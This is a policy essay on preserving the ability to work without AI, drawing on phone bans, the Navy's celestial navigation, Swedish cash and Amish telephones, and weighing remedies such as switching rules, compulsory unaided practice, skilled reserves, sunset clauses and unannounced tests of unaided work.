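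The best recent evidence on such rules comes from *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), which studies American schools where students lock their phones in magnetic pouches for the school day. The paper compares how results changed in schools that adopted pouches with how they changed in similar schools that didn't.

The pouches reduced phone use. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Location signals from phones on school grounds had fallen only about 30% by the third year, but those signals also come from adults' phones and from phones that are on but not in use.

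| Outcome | Effect of adopting pouches |
|---|---|
| Suspensions | Up about 16% in the first year, then back to normal |
| Students' well-being | Down 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, up 0.16 by the third |
| Test scores overall | Close to zero, with gains above 0.008 standard deviations ruled out |
| High-school test scores | Up about 0.024 standard deviations, mostly in maths |
| Middle-school test scores | Down by about half that amount |
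| Attendance, attention in class, online bullying | No clear improvement |

The gain in well-being is respectable compared with the 0.09 standard deviations that an earlier experiment found when adults gave up Facebook for four weeks. But only the schools that adopted pouches earliest had reached their third year of using them, so part of the improvement may reflect differences between those schools and the others. Most schools that adopted pouches also already had milder phone rules, so the study can't show what would happen if a school went from no rules to a strict ban.

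The test score results are disappointing for anyone who expected phone-free lessons to restore earlier levels of learning. Students may have found other distractions, including their laptops, or phones may never have reduced scores much. Allcott and colleagues cite mixed results from other bans, with improvements in England and Rio de Janeiro, none in Sweden, and small gains in a Florida district in the second year. Thomas Dee, one of the researchers, called the early experience "sobering" but said benefits might come as schools adjust (Zaske, 2026, *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*).

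The return to phone-free schools was easier than the Navy's return because nobody had to relearn anything. Teachers could still teach without phones, which most lessons had never needed. The hard part was getting everyone to stop together, which students didn't necessarily welcome. In a February 2026 Gallup survey that scored opinions from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), parents averaged 0.37 on all-day phone pouches and students −0.35. The college students who would pay to lose TikTok were older, and were considering a month without one app rather than every school day without a phone.

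### How the Amish handled the telephone

Amish churches often decide on a technology before most members have it. In *The Amish*, Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt describe how a few members may start using something new while the others watch how it affects family and church life. If it causes little trouble, the church may quietly come to accept it. If it seems harmful, leaders raise it with the congregation, and members affirm the rules together at a meeting before the twice-yearly communion. Members who have already bought a forbidden device usually get time to dispose of it.

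Diane Zimmerman Umble traced the best-known reversal in *Holding the Line* (1996). In the first decade of the twentieth century, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Several households shared a line and could listen to each other's calls. In one Amish account, the trouble began when a woman overheard others gossiping about her. Members also feared that calls would replace visits and tie homes more closely to the outside world. Around 1910 the church banned telephones from homes. Some members left in a split at about that time, though they also disagreed with the church about shunning.

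The Amish families who gave up their telephones could go back to a way of life that their neighbours had never left. But the ban did not hold completely, because people still needed to call a doctor or a vet. From the 1930s onwards, churches gradually accepted shared telephones in small sheds away from the house, and later telephones for Amish businesses. The churches had given up on keeping members off the telephone, but for decades they mostly kept it from interrupting life at home. Mobile phones, which need no wire or shed, have since made that boundary much harder to maintain.

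This way of deciding depends on baptismal promises and the threat of shunning. A town council that held a similar meeting about AI could not expect the losing side to comply.

### What the cases suggest for AI

| Case | What had survived | Who organised the return | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celestial navigation | A course at another academy, sextants, older officers | Senior commanders | Taught again, practised unevenly |
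| Swedish cash | Notes, coins and many of the services that handle them | Government and parliament | Many shops must accept it, but the law is too new to judge |
| Phones in schools | Teachers and lessons that didn't need phones | Schools and state governments | Much less use, in school hours only |
| Amish telephones | Visiting, and neighbours who had never had one | Churches | Out of the house, but not out of use |

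People did not abandon the new technology in any of these cases. Ships still navigate by GPS, Swedes pay by card, students get their phones back in the afternoon, and the Amish make calls from sheds. If AI follows the same pattern, reversal will probably mean keeping unaided work as a backup or reserving certain times and places for it, such as a supervised exam or a weekly hospital shift. That is a much smaller task than getting a whole society to stop using AI, and the example of the *Essex* suggests that a backup can work if people practise it.

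Each return also had an organiser with authority over at least some of the people involved, as did the kibbutzim that voted for reform and the firms that reversed automation. Sweden's parliament can order shops to take cash but can't make customers carry it, so the law alone may not revive everyday use. A school can keep AI out of its classrooms but has little control over homework, where the Chinese students seem to have lost the most. No organisation can set a rule for all freelance translators and their clients.

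The obstacles to reversal change over time. Taking AI away from people who learned their work without it may resemble a phone ban, where the main problem is getting everyone to act together. A generation later, it would be more like the Navy's problem, because someone would have to rebuild the teaching. The Naval Academy could borrow materials from a similar institution that had kept its course. If training programmes all adopt the same AI tools within a few years, there may be no such institution left.

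These four cases are here because people organised some kind of return, so they can't show how common reversal is. They also can't prove which conditions matter, since failed attempts may have had an organiser and surviving experts too. The Coast Guard Academy is a rough comparison. It faced the same threats to GPS as the Navy, still taught some of the theory of celestial navigation, and had cadets using a sextant aboard its sailing ship. But it ended its dedicated course in about 2005 and had not brought it back ten years later, when the Naval Academy resumed its lessons.

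## Which policies keep going back possible?

Each policy that could keep it possible to go back to working without AI removes only one of the obstacles. For example, a rule that makes it cheap to leave an AI supplier doesn't help a firm that has nobody left to do the work.

### Leaving a supplier

The European Union's Data Act has detailed rules on switching away from "data processing services", mainly cloud computing. Articles 23 to 31 let a customer move to a similar service or to its own servers after no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically impossible. A switch should take about three months, or nine at worst, unless the customer wants longer. Providers may charge what a switch costs them, but from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it.

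Customers will still face other expenses. They may have to pay engineers to reconnect their programs, pay two providers during the changeover, and rebuild any feature the new provider lacks (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). Leaving a fixed-term contract early can also bring a penalty. Amendments under negotiation would confirm that such penalties are legal if they are proportionate. They would also free many smaller providers from most switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The Council of the EU announced in October that member governments had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the amendments are not yet law. Lawyers disagree about how much online software the Data Act covers, so it may not apply to every AI assistant.

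British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, but fewer than 1% change provider each year, according to the *Summary of final decision* from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports that the CMA blamed exit fees, incompatible interfaces, slow connections between clouds and a shortage of skills. Some customers may stay because they are satisfied. The CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on fees and compatibility instead of opening another investigation, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*.

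The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) also requires the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers", to let users transfer data such as their posts or purchase history to another company. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that more than 40 companies have built these transfers into their services, but this figure doesn't show how many people have switched platforms. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that none of the 23 services the DMA covered in April 2026 was an AI assistant, and that the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the law's list of service types. The list already includes virtual assistants, though, so the Commission might be able to cover some chatbots without changing the law.

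In December 2026 the European Commission extended the Digital Markets Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. It had found that their proprietary features made switching difficult, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The companies have six months to comply.

Moving a chat history is already fairly easy. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and in 2025 Anthropic let Claude users import memories from other assistants. EU data protection law gives people a right to move data they provided to one service to another, but regulators have interpreted this right as excluding what a company infers from the data, so it may not cover an assistant's own notes about its user. Sanders and Schneier propose making those notes portable, which would cost companies little. But a file describing someone's health,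 work and relationships is valuable to a thief, so the recipient needs to prove that the user asked for the transfer.

Such rules probably help customers. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T lowered its prices for toll-free service when American firms became able, in 1993, to keep their toll-free numbers after changing carrier. But none of these rules helps a firm return to working without AI. The Data Act covers moving to other providers or to the customer's own servers, but not returning the work to the customer's own staff. Airbnb could export the records of all 80,000 daily conversations and still lack the 1,700 people it would need to handle that many. The records would be of some use, since new staff could learn from past cases.

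### Practising without AI

Airlines provide a precedent for making people practise work that a machine usually does. In 2013 and 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued safety alerts that encouraged but did not require airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA's rules for simulators are stronger, and since 2019 they have required American airlines to train pilots in tasks such as flying by hand when the speed readings are unreliable.

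No general law in the EU or the United States seems to require people to practise their work without AI, but an employer could adopt such a rule now. Park and colleagues simulated several versions of it, with an AI nine-tenths as capable as a fully skilled person.

| Share of work that people must do without AI | Capability they keep (full skill = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
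| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues favour 20%, or one day in a five-day week, because it preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. But people would still lose more than two-thirds of their skill. Only the 40% rule exceeds 0.5, the researchers' threshold for a resilient population. The first tenth adds only about half as much as the third or fourth, so a token amount of practice achieves little. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that people with little skill learn very slowly.

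They estimate that a 20% rule would reduce output on practice days by about a fifth. That looks too low. If output matches capability, someone with a capability of 0.31 produces about a third of what the AI does, so a weekly practice day would lose two-thirds of a day's work, or 13% of the week's output. Someone who still had full skill would lose no output, because they would be better than this AI. An employer would therefore lose much less output to compulsory practice if it started before its staff lost the skill.

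Lambiotte's model suggests that regular practice makes it easier to go back to working without AI, as well as slowing the loss of skill. Slower forgetting alone delays lock-in but doesn't change the threshold at which people go back. If people forget a quarter as fast as they relearn, a temporary advantage for AI has to last about 37 weeks to lock them in, instead of 16. Lambiotte didn't model compulsory practice, but under the same equations, someone who works alone a fifth of the time settles at a skill of 0.2 instead of zero, and would start from there if they gave up AI. That would raise the threshold calculated under weak selection from 0.29 to 0.43, so people would go back while AI users were still earning a good deal more.

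Many adults would resent a rule that made them practise a skill they were content to lose. Their objection is strong if nobody else depends on them having the skill. A novelist who always wants to draft with AI harms nobody by forgetting how to draft alone, and a government should not make her practise. The objection is weaker for a surgeon, whose patients would suffer if the AI failed during an operation and she could not continue without it. Students also have less reason to object, since they enrolled in order to practise.

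### Training people who return

Lambiotte suggests supporting people who go back to independent work, for instance with training, because faster relearning raises the threshold of return in the model. Similarly, British nurses who have not practised the 450 hours required every three years to stay registered can take a return-to-practice course.

Money might help as much as teaching, because returners in the model give up when they see AI users earning more. Suppose AI users earn 60% of what an expert earns, and a returner starts with no skill and relearns at Lambiotte's speed. Before catching up, the returner would earn less than an AI user by a total of about 1.2 weeks of an expert's pay. A grant of that size would remove the short-term reason to quit. For a skill that took ten years to adapt instead of five weeks, the shortfall would be 2.3 years of an expert's pay, which few employers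 would offer. Support for returners is therefore realistic mainly for skills that come back quickly.

A training scheme is cheaper than constant practice because it doesn't have to start until somebody wants to return. But if the teachers leave the profession before then, there will be nobody to hire.

Developers can also build tools that make users do part of the task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced study modes in 2025 that guide students with questions. In the Turkish trial, a tutor that withheld answers prevented the loss in exam scores that ordinary ChatGPT caused, so this approach has better evidence than most. But these tools take longer to use, and students can avoid them by opening another chatbot. Portability makes switching easier by letting students take years of stored context with them.

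### Keeping people who can do the work

A right to human review gives an institution a reason to employ people who can judge a case. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as the refusal of a loan. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives a delayed starting date of 2 December 2027 for the rules on systems in one of the Act's main lists, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

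Suppose customers of the insurer with 2,000 claims a day ask for human review of 2% of them. That makes 40 reviews a day, enough work for four handlers. The right to review would preserve the company's skill at judging claims, and those four could train others, but they could not take over from the AI. They might also review poorly. In a 2022 study of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. Reviewers get much more practice if they decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer than if they only approve its answers.

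Some places go further and protect the alternative itself. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva backed a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. It is still unclear how much this right will require of public offices. A staffed counter, like cash in Swedish shops, also costs more per use as fewer people use it, so officials will be tempted to shorten its hours until hardly anyone can use it. A law can prevent this by setting minimum opening hours and maximum waiting times.

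Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have plans for leaving the suppliers of technology services that support critical functions. These exit plans can involve bringing the work back in-house, but a bank can do that by running an AI system on its own computers, so the law doesn't ensure that any employee could do the job without it. Regulators could also require firms to show that staff can perform a minimum amount of critical work by hand. They would have to check that staff practise, since Navy crews often skipped their daily exercises.

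Park and colleagues give a reason to protect teaching materials as well as staff. In their simulations, recovery takes 78 time units if people who have lost a skill have almost nothing to build on, and 28 if they have much more. They recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Manuals are cheap to store, but a hospital has to rewrite them when it changes its equipment, even if nobody has opened them for years.

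### Paying for a reserve

People who keep a skill protect others who don't, so there is a case for paying them. Japan gives each of its "Living National Treasures", masters of traditional arts and crafts such as puppet theatre or pottery, two million yen a year (roughly $13,000) to maintain their art and train successors. The scheme supports at most 116 people at a time, which can be enough to keep a craft from dying out but would be too few to staff a hospital system.

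An insurer would need a larger reserve, with less commitment from each member. If it kept 20 handlers and paid 180 former ones to settle real claims for 12 days a year each, it would buy 2,160 days of work a year, about as much as ten full-time employees provide, and could call on 200 people in an emergency. Employing all 180 permanently would cost 18 times as much. The reservists would also do useful work on their practice days, which would reduce the net cost.

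One weakness of the plan is that several insurers might be counting on the same reservists, most of whom would have other jobs. This would hardly matter if only one insurer's AI failed, but if a shared supplier failed, every insurer would call them at once. A regulator could keep a register showing how many people have committed to more than one employer. The reserve would also age, as the volunteer navigators did, unless it recruited people who had never settled claims for a living and gave them far more than 12 days of training.

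An individual employer has little reason to pay for skills that its competitors could use, so the money would probably have to come from a levy or from taxes. Sanders and Schneier suggest that American states could tax AI companies to pay for public services, including job training, and compare this with Maryland's tax on digital advertising. Some of that money could reasonably pay for a reserve. But governments often cut spending on preparation for emergencies that haven't happened, and an unused reserve looks most wasteful when people trust AI most.

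### Deciding together when to stop

A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This solves part of the problem of acting together, which better training and a paid reserve leave unsolved. Suppose a city lets AI decide benefit claims for three years. If the council does nothing, the permission ends, so those who want to continue have to argue for renewing it. Residents then get something like the all-or-nothing decision about the whole system that Ithaca's railway passengers never had.

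Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In 2001, the US Congress put an end date on 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Renewal can become a habit, especially if an agency has reorganised its work around the power. The city's council would face the same pressure if it had dismissed its benefits staff in the first year, because it would have to renew the permission or stop paying benefits. A sunset clause on AI therefore needs a rule that keeps enough staff in place until the vote.

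Staged adoption preserves the old way while people find out how the new one performs. To evaluate Progresa, Mexico's programme of payments to poor families, researchers randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start receiving money in 1998, and the rest joined about a year and a half later. The comparison showed that the payments kept more children in school. A school system could introduce AI tutoring this way, with 20 of 60 schools starting now, 20 in three years and 20 in six. Until the sixth year, at least 20 schools would still have teachers who worked without the tutor and pupils who had learned without it. The gap between stages has to be long enough for harm to appear, which took about two years for the losses in the Chinese entrance exams.

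If the tutor is excellent, the pupils in those 20 schools will have missed it for six years. Random selection at least makes the delay fair, and the system could shorten it if early results were very good. The comparison would also measure only the effect of the school's tutor, not of AI as a whole, because pupils at the later schools can use AI at home.

People find it easier to agree on when to stop before they have a stake in continuing. Medical researchers routinely set stopping conditions before a trial begins. In 2002, an American trial of combined hormone therapy for postmenopausal women ended early because breast cancer cases had passed a limit set in advance, and prescriptions across the country fell sharply. That reversal may have gone too far, because later analyses suggested that the risks were lower for women who started treatment soon after menopause. Some of these women had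 probably given up a treatment that was helping them.

A stopping condition also needs enough data. Suppose a hospital will suspend its colonoscopy software if doctors working without it find growths in fewer than 25.4% of patients, halfway between the two rates in the Polish study. If the hospital checks 200 unaided procedures, it will raise a false alarm about one time in six and miss a real decline of the Polish size almost as often. With 800 procedures, each error happens at most about 3% of the time. A small hospital can't collect that many quickly, so hospitals would do better to pool their results.

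Waiting is hardest to sustain when competitors don't wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment with a short pause fixed in advance. The company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Two weeks may be enough to notice that a model behaves badly, but not that researchers who use it are losing their own skills. The company can also drop the rule whenever it likes, and other developers don't have to follow it.

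A company can pause briefly on its own without losing much. But a firm that waited three years could lose its customers, leaving one fewer organisation working the old way. Longer waits therefore need a rule that covers all the competitors, such as a condition of a professional licence or of a public contract. A national rule can't bind foreign firms, so it would work better for schools, courts and hospitals, which mostly serve people nearby, than for software companies.

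### Testing whether people could still go back

The FAA's alerts and the Navy's daily exercises show how easily a rule can exist only on paper. An organisation can employ the required number of people, store the manuals and still be unable to do the work, so the practical check is to have its people try. The tests below check for different obstacles.

| Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Export everything from one AI supplier and run a sample of work on another | Files, permissions or logs are missing |
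| Have a department work without AI for two weeks | Output is still far below the required minimum in the second week |
| Give recent recruits a supervised task without AI | They do worse than earlier recruits did at the same stage |
| Run the two-week trial at many organisations at once | Several of them call on the same reservists or retired staff |
| Ask people what they would pay to give up AI alone, and for everyone to give it up | They would pay for everyone to stop but would not stop alone |

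A two-week trial without AI is better than a one-day trial because it gives staff time to readjust. If output stays low after that, the organisation has lost either skill or staff, and it can tell which by comparing each person's output with what they produced before AI. If an insurer's claims handlers each still settle ten claims a day, as they did before AI, they have kept their skills and the company has too few of them. Two weeks is too short to show how fast a lost skill comes back, so measuring that would require a small group to work without AI for several months.

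A trial of working without AI shouldn't put the public at risk. When the USS *Essex* crossed the Pacific without electronic navigation on the bridge, a second team watched its position by GPS. A hospital could similarly have AI check each scan after the doctor has recorded a decision. The doctor would get real practice, the hospital would learn what the doctor missed, and the patient would still benefit from the software. This can't test whether the hospital would cope with its computers switched off, so the hospital would also need an occasional drill with simulated patients.

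When an organisation tests whether it can work without AI for a fortnight, its managers have reasons to make the results look good. If they know the date, they can schedule their best people and postpone difficult cases. An outside inspector could instead choose the fortnight at short notice and pick the staff at random. Publishing the results would let customers and voters see which organisations had a working alternative. It would also show attackers which ones didn't, so for power grids and payment systems the detailed results should probably go only to the regulator.

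The minimum in the test should depend on what people need during a failure. An insurer that can settle 200 of its 2,000 daily claims by hand may be well prepared if those 200 include every claim from a customer who has lost a home, but a hospital that can read only a tenth of its urgent scans is not prepared. Someone has to choose these minimums before the first trial, since an organisation that has just failed a trial will be tempted to decide that the work it couldn't do wasn't essential.
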